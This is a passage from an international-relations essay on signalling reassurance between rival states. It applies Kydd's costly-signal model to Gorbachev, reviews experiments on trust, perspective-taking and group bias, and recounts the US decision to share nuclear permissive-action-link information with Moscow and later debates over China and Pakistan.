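Security seekers and expansionists stand to gain the same reward, 2*t*, from a first step, but they expect to lose different amounts by taking it. When trust is low, the reward is small because the rival is probably an expansionist who will never cooperate, so a security seeker will take only a small first step. The range of steps that a security seeker would take and an expansionist would not is also narrow, because a security seeker's expected loss is smaller only to the extent that it might meet another security seeker. At *t* = 0.1, that loss is 0.8α, compared with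 α for an expansionist. The width of the range is 4*t*² / (1 − 2*t*), which shrinks to less than a quarter of its size when trust falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

The range of first steps that work never shrinks to nothing, and Kydd concluded that security seekers can always find signals that will let them cooperate, however little they trust each other at first. Yoder and Haynes, who tested the model on students in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), explain that at low trust, an overly large first step scares off even security seekers, while some expansionists will also take an overly small one, so it fully convinces nobody. They add that if each state expects the other to defect no matter what, both defect in both rounds at any level of trust, an outcome Kydd set aside as unrealistic. Reassurance is therefore possible in the model but not guaranteed.

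### Fitting the model to Gorbachev

Gorbachev took larger steps over time, which is roughly the strategy the model implies for a state that nobody trusts. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed the move, noting that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, so any Soviet leader could have made it.

Gorbachev gave up more in the INF Treaty, but an expansionist might have signed it too. The Soviet Union kept thousands of long-range warheads that could reach the same West European cities, the treaty eliminated the American Pershing II, and the Soviets still had far more tanks than NATO. Withdrawing tanks and assault units from Eastern Europe was better evidence of defensive intent, since a state that planned to attack would have needed them there, and the loss of Eastern Europe itself was stronger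 evidence still.

The model also partly explains how Reagan and Bush's advisers could disagree without either side being stubborn or naive. If a security-seeking Soviet Union was four times as likely as an expansionist one to do everything Gorbachev had done by the end of 1988, someone who started with trust of one third would have reached 67 percent, enough to cooperate under the payoffs above. Someone who started at 10 percent would have reached only 31 percent and held back.

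Some of Gorbachev's steps carried no military risk. He let the physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile in December 1986. In his speech at the United Nations, he said that nobody was in prison for political or religious beliefs any longer, promised easier emigration, and said his government was considering ending the jamming of foreign radio. The United States could not have exploited these reforms by attacking, so a security seeker could make them even if it trusted its rival very little. They would have hurt a hard-liner who depended on repression and a foreign enemy. But the reforms were weaker evidence about Soviet plans for Europe than tank withdrawals were, because a government can treat its own people better and still want its neighbor's land.

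The model fits poorly in one respect. In it, both states move at the same time, and a security seeker whose cooperation goes unanswered learns that its rival is expansionist and stops cooperating. Gorbachev got little in return for a year after his speech but kept going. In *Power, interests and trust*, Forsberg (1999) describes the end of the Cold War as a process of growing trust, and some of that trust had to grow in Moscow. Gorbachev could not have agreed to let a united Germany join NATO unless he was fairly sure that the alliance would not attack a weaker Soviet Union.

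### Was the Soviet Union just poor?

Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Cold War Endgame*, trace the Soviet retreat mainly to economic decline. If they are right, the cuts are weak evidence of Soviet intentions, because a country that can no longer pay for its army will cut it whether its aims are defensive or aggressive.

There is good evidence that money was one reason for the cuts. When Gorbachev made his remark about spending twice as much as the Americans, he wanted to spend less. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* noted at the time that the Soviet Union was short of young men to draft, so an army of 5.1 million was becoming hard to fill anyway. The National Intelligence Council called Gorbachev's economic agenda "an overriding consideration".

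The model can account for this. Suppose that either type of state saves an amount *s* on its army if it cooperates in the first round. The saving gives an expansionist more reason to pose as a security seeker, so the lower limit rises from 2*t* to 2*t* + *s*. It also makes a security seeker willing to take a larger first step, so the upper limit rises to (2*t* + *s*) / (1 − 2*t*). With *t* at 0.2, the range is 0.4 to 0.67 without savings and 0.6 to 1 if *s* is 0.2. A first step worth 0.5 would therefore be convincing from a rich state but not from a poor one, which has to take a larger step.

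By this reasoning, Western skeptics were right to discount the troop cuts, but they had less reason to discount Moscow's decision to let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall in 1989. Supplying the region with cheap oil and gas cost Moscow money, but a state that still hoped to dominate the continent would have needed the region as a base. Economic weakness also left room for disagreement over policy. The defense minister and the head of the KGB faced the same economy as Gorbachev, yet they joined a coup against him in August 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth explain well why some retreat was likely, but they are less convincing on why it went so far with so little bloodshed.

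### Intentions that change

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato are offensive realists, who hold that great powers can almost never be confident of one another's intentions and must plan for the worst. A peaceful state may get a new leader, and an expansionist one may behave well until it has a better chance to expand. Rosato tests this view on Gorbachev's years in his chapter *The End of the Cold War*. He thinks American and Soviet leaders remained uncertain of each other's intentions between 1985 and 1990.

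They probably did, but they cooperated anyway, and the model explains why they could. With the payoffs above, a security seeker will cooperate in the final round as long as the chance that its rival has turned expansionist is below one half. That limit is lower when betrayal would do more harm, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. If betrayal would be ruinous, planning for the worst is close to sensible, though Yoder and Haynes are right that a rational state still cannot ignore the information in a costly signal.

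Gorbachev's cuts also limited what a successor could do. A new Soviet leader could have reversed the policy in a day, but he would have needed months to bring the tanks back, and NATO would have seen them coming. This protection was only partial in 1989, because the army was storing many of the tanks instead of scrapping them. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the two alliances signed in November 1990, strengthened the protection by limiting each alliance to 20,000 tanks and requiring both to destroy or convert the excess under inspection.

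### The danger of reassuring

Evan Montgomery's 2006 article *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma* raised a different difficulty. A state that disarms to prove its good intentions makes itself easier to attack. A frightened state won't accept a large risk, and a small one doesn't prove good intentions because an expansionist would accept it too. Offensive realists call this a Goldilocks problem and doubt that the risk is ever both large enough to be convincing and small enough to accept.

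Kydd answers that some step always lies between the limits. That is mathematically correct but of little use at the bottom of the table. At *t* = 0.1, a government aiming for the middle of the range would fall outside the range if it misjudged the value of the step by more than about 11 percent. No foreign ministry can measure the stakes of an arms cut that precisely, and it would also have to know how much its rival trusts it. So Montgomery is right about rivals who are nearly certain of each other's hostility.

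Gorbachev faced an easier problem because his nuclear weapons protected him. However many tanks he gave up, invading the Soviet Union would still have been suicidal, so he had little to lose if the West took advantage. If the payoff for cooperating and being betrayed rises from 0 to 0.5 for both types, the range of step sizes that separates them at *t* = 0.1 moves from 0.2–0.25 to 0.36–0.57. A government can then take larger steps and needs much less precision in choosing their size. A state without such protection, or one that feared giving its rival overwhelming power, could not have copied him safely.

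### Jervis on the Cold War

Robert Jervis, who popularized the idea of the spiral, concluded in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) that the Cold War had elements of a security dilemma but was rooted in a clash of social systems. If it had been a pure security dilemma, Western leaders could have ended it decades earlier by proving that they meant no harm.

In a security dilemma, both sides would accept the status quo, but Jervis argued that Soviet leaders would not. They had no plan to conquer Western Europe, and the archives have produced no sign of one, but they believed that history was moving toward Communism and that they had a duty to help it along. When John Kennedy complained to Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961 that Moscow was trying to eliminate free systems in countries friendly to the United States, Khrushchev replied that the spread of Communist ideas was not Soviet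 policy but a law of social development, and that nobody could stop it. The United States would gladly have kept the world as it was, but it did not believe the Soviet Union would allow that. It therefore tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever it could, which looked like expansion to Moscow.

Jervis called this a "deep" security dilemma, one that better communication cannot resolve. Stalin, the extreme case, saw rivals as mortal threats and needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. It is hard to imagine him feeling safe unless the United States left Europe. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin remembers being so startled by the argument that he asked Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not, and Jervis answered with questions of his own.

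Jervis wrote that the Cold War ended only after Gorbachev gave up the idea that international politics was a form of class struggle. Gorbachev did so openly in his speech at the United Nations, where he called for relations between states to be free of ideology. On this account, his signals worked because the Soviet Union had changed. Kydd's model treats each state's type as fixed and analyzes how a state can make its type known. Combined with Jervis's history, the model explains how the West found out about a change that had already taken place in Moscow, but it explains much less about what caused that change.

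Jervis found real spirals within the larger conflict. After the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union could be sure of retaliating against a nuclear attack, neither side wanted missile superiority as a means of coercion. Each feared falling behind, and the arms they bought out of that fear created further conflict. Tanks in Europe were an even clearer case. The Soviet Union kept a huge force there that was built to attack, though its leaders did not seriously consider an unprovoked offensive after 1950, and the United States responded with more nuclear weapons and more ways to use them. A defensive posture would have served Soviet interests long before Gorbachev adopted one. According to Jervis, few civilian leaders in Moscow knew much about the army's plans, and Leonid Brezhnev and his immediate successors did not want to challenge the generals over them.

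## Laboratory and survey tests of trust between rivals

Kydd's model shows how rational states could reassure each other, but real leaders may not reason that way. Historical cases are a poor test, because nobody can be certain what kind of state the Soviet Union was in 1988 or measure how much Reagan trusted it. In a laboratory, researchers decide which players are peaceful and which are greedy, and can ask them what they believe about each other.

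### Playing Kydd's game for money

Yoder and Haynes ran the game at Purdue University in Indiana with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. For each game, a computer paired two people and made each one either a security seeker or an expansionist. The second-round payoffs were the ones in Kydd's model, with each point worth 33 cents, so a security seeker earned a dollar if both players cooperated and nothing if only the other player defected.

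Players knew their own type but only the probability (one-third, one-half or two-thirds) that their partner was a security seeker. In the model, trust is this probability. The first round was worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players saw each other's moves, guessed each other's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how sure they were. Then they played the second round.

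Costly signals worked as Kydd expected. When the first round was worth very little, many expansionists cooperated in the hope of gaining more from a later betrayal. Their cooperation fell sharply when the round's value rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and more gradually after that, while security seekers cooperated at about the same rate until the value passed 0.6. Security seekers made fewer than 60 percent of cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Since about half of all players were security seekers, a cooperative move at the lowest stakes was very weak evidence of a player's motives, while at the highest it raised the odds that the player was a security seeker about fivefold. Players' trust also rose more after a cooperative first move when the stakes were higher.

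Two security seekers were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first round had moderate stakes. At low stakes the signal carried too little risk to be convincing, and at high stakes few people would risk sending it. This counts against the offensive realists' view that no signal can be both safe enough to send and convincing. There was much less support for Kydd's stronger claim that security seekers can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first.

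| What Yoder and Haynes measured | Kydd's model | The players |
|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking pairs who both cooperated in round two, at high trust and the best stakes | 100% | 54% |
| The same at low trust, with round one worth 0.8 or 1 | 100% | 20–40% |
| Security seekers who defected in round one although cooperating would have paid | 0% | 43% |

At low trust, a first step is convincing in the model if its stakes are between about 0.67 and 2. Stakes of 0.8 and 1 are well inside that range, but 60 to 80 percent of the peaceful pairs ended in conflict.

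Those figures make the players look more suspicious than they were, because a pair counted as a failure if either player defected. If the players chose independently, a pair success rate of 30 percent would mean that about 55 percent of them cooperated. Counting pairs is still right because peace needs both sides, but a minority of pessimists can cause most pairs to fail.

The pessimists also earned less. When trust was high and the first round was worth 0.6, security seekers who cooperated in that round earned 91 cents on average, while those who defected earned 65 cents. When cooperating was the better choice, players who defected were worse at judging their partners. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for the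 cooperators. They did not improve with practice, though each session ran for at least 24 games.

Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a habit of some people and not a rational response to danger. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, makes the structural realist argument that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost invariably causes them to compete. In the laboratory, everyone faced the same structure, and many people cooperated anyway. But each pessimist gives the others more reason to be careful, so a world with enough pessimists could look much as Rosato describes.

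Cooperation was in some ways easier in the laboratory than in diplomacy. Players knew exactly how much trust was warranted, saw each other's moves without error, and lost only small sums if betrayed. Yoder and Haynes also deliberately set the trust levels high, after trial runs that used only low levels produced far less cooperation than the model predicted. But the players could not talk, and they had only one chance to reassure a partner before the final round. Gorbachev took several steps over five years, so the failures at low trust are weaker evidence against a long campaign like his than against a single gesture.

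### Signals that senders overrate

Receivers also undervalued costly signals in experiments on deterrence, where the sender wants to prove that it will fight. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, made some players more resolved than others and let them spend money to show it. The more resolved players spent more, but their opponents backed down less than the spenders had expected. A government that makes a costly gesture is likely to overestimate how much its rival learned from it, which is another kind of false second-order belief.

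Some kinds of cost may make signals credible at lower levels than others. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) compared money spent up front, payments due later, penalties for breaking one's word, and "reducible costs", which the sender pays up front but can recover depending on its later behavior. All four made signals more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. To reassure a rival this way, a state might hand over a deposit that it gets back as long as its missiles stay in storage.

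A public promise of peace can also be a costly signal if voters will punish a leader for breaking it. In a 2017 experiment, Quek found that leaders who promised not to fight and then fought lost support both because the public disliked the inconsistency and because they gave up the approval that comes from staying out of a war. The experiment measured the reaction at home, not whether a foreign rival would believe the promise. A rival has little reason to believe it if the leader seems to have no voters to fear or could easily blame someone else for the war.

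### The security dilemma in two publics

Unlike students playing for cents, Americans and Chinese have a history with each other. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments on the public in both countries to look for the false second-order belief that starts a spiral. *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024) reports evidence of that belief in both publics, with more among the Chinese.

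Other experiments suggest that the Chinese respondents were not worse at imagining another point of view. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a review for the US Army War College, describes a test in which a "director" tells a participant to move objects around a grid, some of which the director cannot see. Sixty-five percent of the American participants asked for clarification or moved the wrong object, but only one Chinese participant did. A similar test found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese participants, so the cultural gap may be smaller than these results suggest. Neither test shows that skill at seeing what another person sees makes anyone less suspicious of a foreign government.

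Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, though American views may be becoming as negative. Geography may explain some of the difference, since American warships and bases are close to China's coast and China has no equivalent off California.

### Why seeing the other side's view can make things worse

In the 2024 experiment, asking people to take the rival's perspective often made them favor escalation, although scholars and diplomats often recommend empathy as the cure for a spiral. The effect depended on what people already thought of the rival, and the same action by the other country could produce a softer response in some people and a harder one in others.

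One reason is that people have to guess at the other side's perspective. Abbe's review suggests that they tend to project their own thoughts onto members of their own group and rely on stereotypes for outsiders. In one experiment, German participants were more likely to assume that someone knew what they knew if that person had a German name rather than a Turkish one. An American who thinks China wants to dominate Asia and tries to think like a Chinese leader will probably just imagine that ambition in more detail. Quek and colleagues found that perspective-taking can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat. Taiwan is an obvious case, since understanding how much Beijing wants the island does not make the two governments' aims easier to reconcile.

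Another reason is that people who try to understand someone else's fear often get it wrong. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) asked half of 839 Americans why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and had them rate nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other half tried to guess the answers of people who were worried about the issue. Guessers who thought the issue dangerous themselves did well. The others landed in the right range less often than random answers would have, but when they missed, they missed by less. Landau-Wells infers that they were trying but had the wrong idea of the worried people. Asking guessers to consider the other people's emotions first did not help.

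Each government in a security dilemma thinks its own weapons are harmless, which puts it in the position of the guessers who did worst. Guessing what frightens a foreign rival is presumably even harder, because Landau-Wells's subjects were fellow citizens with no reason to deceive each other.

Correctly understanding a rival's fear can lead to escalation. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival is a security seeker, and it will show restraint only if it sees at least an even chance that the rival will too. If it assumes that a peaceful rival feels safe and would hold back nine times out of ten, it puts the chance of restraint at 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, and holds back. Then it considers the rival's point of view and realizes that a peaceful rival would be frightened and would hold back only half the time. Its estimate drops to 40 percent, and it arms. The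 result is an arms race, even though the government understands its rival better and thinks no worse of it. The insight is useful only if the government also acts to reduce the fear, for example by explaining an exercise in advance or canceling it.

The evidence on perspective-taking is mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalyzed survey and experimental data from China and the United States and found that perspective-taking reduced the desire to escalate, though very little of the reduction came from changes in how people saw the security dilemma. It also found that nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves told some of nearly 5,000 Americans to consider the view of China's or India's leader, then asked all of them about a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear weapons. According to Landau-Wells, considering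 the leader's view made people more cooperative only if they had certain party leanings. Perspective-taking seems to work differently on different people, so a government cannot count on it to calm them.

Reminding people of the theory does not seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about factors that are supposed to ease the dilemma: whether defensive weapons can be told from offensive ones, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The experiments tested reminders and not the factors themselves, and telling someone that defensive weapons can look different from offensive ones is much weaker than withdrawing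 six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

These experiments also do not refute Booth and Wheeler's case for security dilemma sensibility, which requires officials to consider whether their own side's conduct has frightened the rival. A person can spend a long time imagining a rival's thoughts without ever asking this. Abbe recommends what she calls perspective seeking, or collecting information that could prove one's assumptions wrong. The Able Archer case supports her. Reagan and his advisers had plenty of opportunity to imagine the Kremlin's view of them before 1983, but Soviet fear became hard to ignore only after a spy reported it from inside the KGB.

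### Committees, instinct and the feeling of power

Leaders seldom interpret a rival alone. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues ran a large experiment in which people judged an adversary's resolve either alone or in groups. The groups started with a higher estimate of that resolve and changed it less in response to new information. Resolve is willingness to fight, which is different from hostile intent. If groups treat evidence about intentions the same way, a costly signal of peace would have to be larger to convince a cabinet than to convince a president, and a bad first impression would last longer.

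An earlier paper by Kertzer and his co-authors, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), reports three experiments on biases that make people more inclined to conflict. One was reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because a rival made it. Groups showed these biases about as much as individuals did, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups were no less biased than uniform ones. A committee in Washington reviewing a Soviet proposal in 1989 would thus have been about as likely as an individual to suspect that it was bad for America because Moscow had offered it.

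In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people default to the deterrence model when they do not stop to think. They draw on an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of what American officials wrote and said during the Cold War, and a case study of Reagan. People who relied on intuition favored standing firm and hitting back, while those who thought carefully favored diplomacy. Only the time-pressure experiment can show that haste is the cause, since hawkish officials may differ from others in many ways besides how long they deliberate. The three researchers think the intuition probably served people well in the conflicts in which it evolved, so they do not consider it foolish.

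But it is the wrong response for a frightened rival, and leaders have the least time in a crisis. This is a reason to value decisions like Leonard Perroots's advice to wait during Able Archer, though he based it on a lack of evidence rather than a theory of reassurance.

Feeling powerful may make the problem worse. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy reports that people who feel their state is powerful see more threats. He found this in experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and the language of American officials during the Cold War. He argues that feeling powerful makes people rely more on gut feelings and existing beliefs, both of which tend to exaggerate danger.

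This is in tension with Jervis's view that a state able to survive a betrayal can afford to be trusting. Both can be right, since actual strength reduces the harm a betrayal would do, while feeling strong makes betrayal seem more likely. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, a state that would lose little from betrayal can show restraint as long as the chance of facing an expansionist is under 50 percent. If feeling powerful raises its estimate of that chance from 15 to 55 percent, it arms despite being safer. Pomeroy also raises the possibility that leaders of rising states feel more fear than leaders of declining ones, the reverse of what most theories assume. Wilhelm's Germany and Gorbachev's Soviet Union both fit, but this is weak evidence, since two fitting cases can be found for almost any claim.

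### Do students and voters stand in for leaders?

Most of the people in these experiments have never made a decision about war. Yoder and Haynes cite research showing that students differ from military officers in how they gather information and make choices. They argue that this should matter little for the direction of their results. If policymakers are more rational than undergraduates, they should follow the model more closely, and costly signals should work better on them. But the same argument weakens the pessimistic findings, because the low rates of cooperation might be specific to students.

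In 2022 Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each pair from the same experiment run on political elites and on ordinary citizens. He found that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two groups. In 43 years of survey data on foreign policy, he also found that many differences in attitudes came from the elites' basic demographic makeup, not from expertise in foreign affairs. It is therefore reasonable to expect leaders to make the same mistakes that Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found in the public.

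*Replication data for public and expert preferences in survey experiments* (2025) describes identical experiments on US State Department employees and the American public. The officials were more opposed than the public to using force against other democracies, and their preferences were stronger in general. Public samples may therefore be a decent guide to the direction of an effect among officials but a poor guide to its size.

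Leaders also differ in how they respond to signals. In a 2018 study, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon tested costly signals on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The signals changed the members' judgments of a state's resolve, as theory predicts, but how credible they found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. This resembles the split between trusting and pessimistic students at Purdue. A gesture meant to reassure a rival may therefore persuade one foreign minister but not another, regardless of how long either has been in office.

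None of these studies put leaders through a real crisis with their own country at risk, and perhaps no experiment can. None included Chinese leaders either, so the evidence on Chinese opinion comes from the public, whose influence on decisions in Beijing is uncertain.

Public opinion still matters to the extent that leaders worry about it. In a survey experiment in China in 2015, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked how people would react if their leader made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose if the leader justified the concession by citing China's peaceful identity or the harm conflict would do to its development, or by accepting United Nations mediation. It fell if the leader backed down under American military threats, most of all among nationalists and hawks. A threat meant to make Beijing give way could therefore make it harder for leaders who want to do so. In a later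 experiment, *Untying Hands* (2022), Quek found that reassurance from the opposing state could reduce public disapproval of a leader who backs down.

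## Sharing nuclear weapon locks with the other side

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right number. In June 1962 the United States decided to fit these locks to all its nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, and six months later it told the Soviet Union about them. Washington wanted to make the Soviet Union less likely to start a nuclear war that no government had ordered. This aim was more modest than that of Gorbachev's arms cuts, which were an attempt to convince a rival that he meant no harm.

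### Why Washington wanted locks

By 1960 the United States had put thousands of nuclear weapons in Western Europe, many of them for allied forces to use in a war. Accounts differ, but in the usual version a congressional party touring the bases that year found an allied aircraft on a runway, carrying a usable nuclear bomb, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American control over the bomb was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

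John Kennedy wondered whether this sort of control was legal. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until the government had plans for locks.

In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him four possible purposes for a lock, from easiest to hardest to achieve. A lock could stop a single deranged person from firing a weapon, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, keep American or allied troops from using weapons without orders in a crisis or a battle, or make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner thought the last of these needed more research. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains his memo and Kennedy's order of June 6. Kennedy chose the widest of five options, which covered American as well as allied forces and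 would cost $23.4 million.

In March 1963 the government gave the locks the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). Wiesner had expected the work to finish in August 1964, but when Greece and Turkey came close to war in 1974, the US defense secretary learned that many short-range weapons still had no locks.

### Telling Moscow

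An earlier proposal to share nuclear information with the Soviet Union had failed. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, suggested that the United States share what it knew about the peaceful uses of atomic energy if the Soviets stopped work on a bomb. Unlike that offer, telling the Soviets about weapon locks did not require them to give up anything in return.

Both governments had reason to fear accidents by then. Kennedy had learned of more than 60 incidents involving American nuclear weapons, and Nikita Khrushchev reportedly admitted that the Soviet Union had had to destroy one of its own missiles in flight over Alaska. Four American officers collected these stories in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996) to argue that Washington should help new nuclear states keep their weapons safe.

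The political scientist Dan Caldwell links the timing of Kennedy's decision to share information about nuclear weapon locks to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union did not put its missile forces on full alert during the crisis, and Kennedy's advisers thought one reason was that Soviet leaders lacked confidence in their control over the weapons. On December 19, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the American locks in general terms at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. The next year, with the White House's approval, American scientists explained the locks to Soviet scientists in Dubrovnik at a meeting of Pugwash, a series of conferences for scientists from both blocs.

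Much of this story comes from press reports, such as a 1969 *Newsweek* article titled "Shh, Let's Tell the Russians", and Caldwell used the word "apparently" in describing part of the administration's thinking. But the speech was public, and the worry behind it was sound because Soviet troops in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons and no coded locks to stop the troops from firing them.

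The news may also have reassured Moscow a little about NATO. Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would gain access to nuclear weapons, and a lock whose code the Americans held was a better safeguard against that than a sentry.

Washington was willing to go further. In 1965 a presidential committee under Roswell Gilpatric recommended that the government consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices. Text is missing from the printed version of its report at the key point, and Caldwell thought the missing text probably referred to the locks. The State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* argued more broadly that the spread of nuclear weapons endangered every country, so all countries had a common interest in stopping it. A few years later, during talks on preventing nuclear accidents, American negotiators were again ready to discuss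 the locks, but the Soviet side showed no interest.

The Soviet Union eventually installed similar devices. In the 1980s Marshal V. F. Tolubko, who commanded its long-range missile forces, acknowledged that modern Soviet missiles had them and that Moscow had received the early American information. He did not settle whether the information had made any difference, and Frketic and colleagues leave the question open. That seems right, since Soviet leaders had always watched their officers closely and might have wanted locks anyway.

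### Two readings of the same device

Kennedy's advisers were running a risk. If weak control had kept the Soviet Union from a full alert in 1962, better control would make one easier in the next crisis. In general, a safety device such as a lock lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt both rivals, but it also removes a reason for the other side to keep its weapons in storage.

The US military resisted the locks at first, then came to see that with them it could scatter weapons widely in a crisis without losing control of them. Wiesner had told Kennedy that headquarters could release the codes to the American custodian in the field at any time, and that the weapons would then be as ready to fire as before.

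To compare the two effects, suppose a rival keeps 100 weapons on alert, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of unauthorized use. Suppose also that locks cut that chance to 1 in 1 million.

| Rival's posture | Weapons on alert | Chance of unauthorized use in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No locks | 100 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Locks, same number on alert | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Locks, three times as many on alert | 300 | 3 in 10,000 |
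| Locks, ten times as many on alert | 1,000 | 10 in 10,000 |

With locks, the rival would have to put more than ten times as many weapons on alert before unauthorized use became more likely than it was without them. Sharing is therefore a good choice if accidents are the only concern. But in the third row the rival has three times as many weapons ready to launch on its leaders' orders, and military planners in the state sharing the locks will focus more on that increase.

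How threatening this is depends on what the weapons are for. Weapons that a rival can disperse are harder to destroy in a first strike, so its leaders have less reason to fire early for fear of losing them. By Jervis's reasoning about retaliatory forces, their opponent should welcome this. But if the same weapons are accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos, extra readiness makes a surprise attack easier.

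A suspicious government may also wonder why its enemy wants it to have locks. Commanders want nuclear weapons to work whenever a legitimate order comes and never otherwise. Locks help with the second aim but make the first somewhat harder to meet. Wiesner pointed out that a locked weapon would be useless if the code never arrived from headquarters. Soviet leaders might have suspected that locks would leave their forces unable to retaliate if an American strike killed the people who held the codes. This was a serious worry by 1983, when Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. The usual remedy is to give the codes to more people in a crisis, which weakens the protection against unauthorized use.

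### What a lock does not show

A lock restrains an officer who wants to fire without orders, but not the government that holds the codes. Locks on the Soviet aircraft that went on alert during Able Archer might have stopped a pilot from acting alone, but they would not have stopped him from carrying out an order from Moscow. According to the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, which examines how smaller nuclear powers control their weapons, locks can only delay use, and the main choice a state has to make is when to lift such controls.

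Installing locks is a poor signal of peaceful intent because an expansionist state wants control over its weapons at least as much as a security-seeking state does. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the Soviet Union is expansionist. Suppose also that an expansionist state would install locks 90 percent of the time, because it plans to move its weapons forward, and a security-seeking state 70 percent of the time. If Moscow then installs locks, Washington's estimate rises to 46 percent.

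Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes it difficult or impossible for a state to carry out a threat, whatever its leaders want. A permissive action link makes it difficult or impossible for an officer acting without authorization to use a nuclear weapon, but it does not limit the president's options.

The absence of a lock is also weak evidence of a state's intentions. Britain apparently saw a demonstration of the American device and decided not to adopt it, but it did not become more aggressive. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a lock is in use. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the US Air Force set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force denied it. Since Americans themselves disagreed about whether the locks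 were in use, Soviet analysts had little chance of knowing.

Sharing information about the locks did not reveal much about American intentions. Even a government that planned to attack the Soviet Union one day would have wanted to avoid a stray Soviet launch in the meantime. Sharing was useful because it made an accident less likely, and perhaps because it let Moscow know that Washington feared one too.

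### China, Pakistan and Russia

Scientific contact between the United States and China resumed after the political opening of the early 1970s, and nuclear cooperation soon followed. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to the field and was eager to learn. In the 1990s China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons, and the Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about how American weapons worked. The two countries' weapons laboratories did cooperate for a few years on guarding nuclear materials. That cooperation ended amid accusations, published by a congressional committee in 1999, that China had stolen American warhead designs.

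At the time, China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which is itself a strong safeguard. Locks are most useful to a state that wants to end that practice, so Washington had some reason to worry that its help would make Chinese weapons more ready for use. According to Pentagon reports, China has since raised the readiness of part of its force anyway. The American refusal therefore did little to prevent this, and it left Washington knowing less about how China controls those weapons.

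The obstacles to sharing locks with Pakistan were legal as well as technical. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. They spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training, but did not hand over locks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union and China but not Pakistan, and forbids them to help any other state make, acquire or gain control over nuclear weapons.

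Stephen Miller of Harvard held that sharing information about weapons technology with a new nuclear state would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if safety was the only motive. Frketic and colleagues replied that the treaty was meant to stop the spread of weapons, and that securing weapons a state already had did not spread them. They conceded that the word "control" in the treaty was awkward for their argument.

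They also predicted that such a state would suspect the Americans of seeking information about its program or a way to stop it from using its weapons. Pakistani officials did fear that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable their warheads. Helping Pakistan would also have affected relations with India, which would have seen a threat in locks that let Pakistan move its weapons closer to the border, even if Washington saw them as a safety measure.

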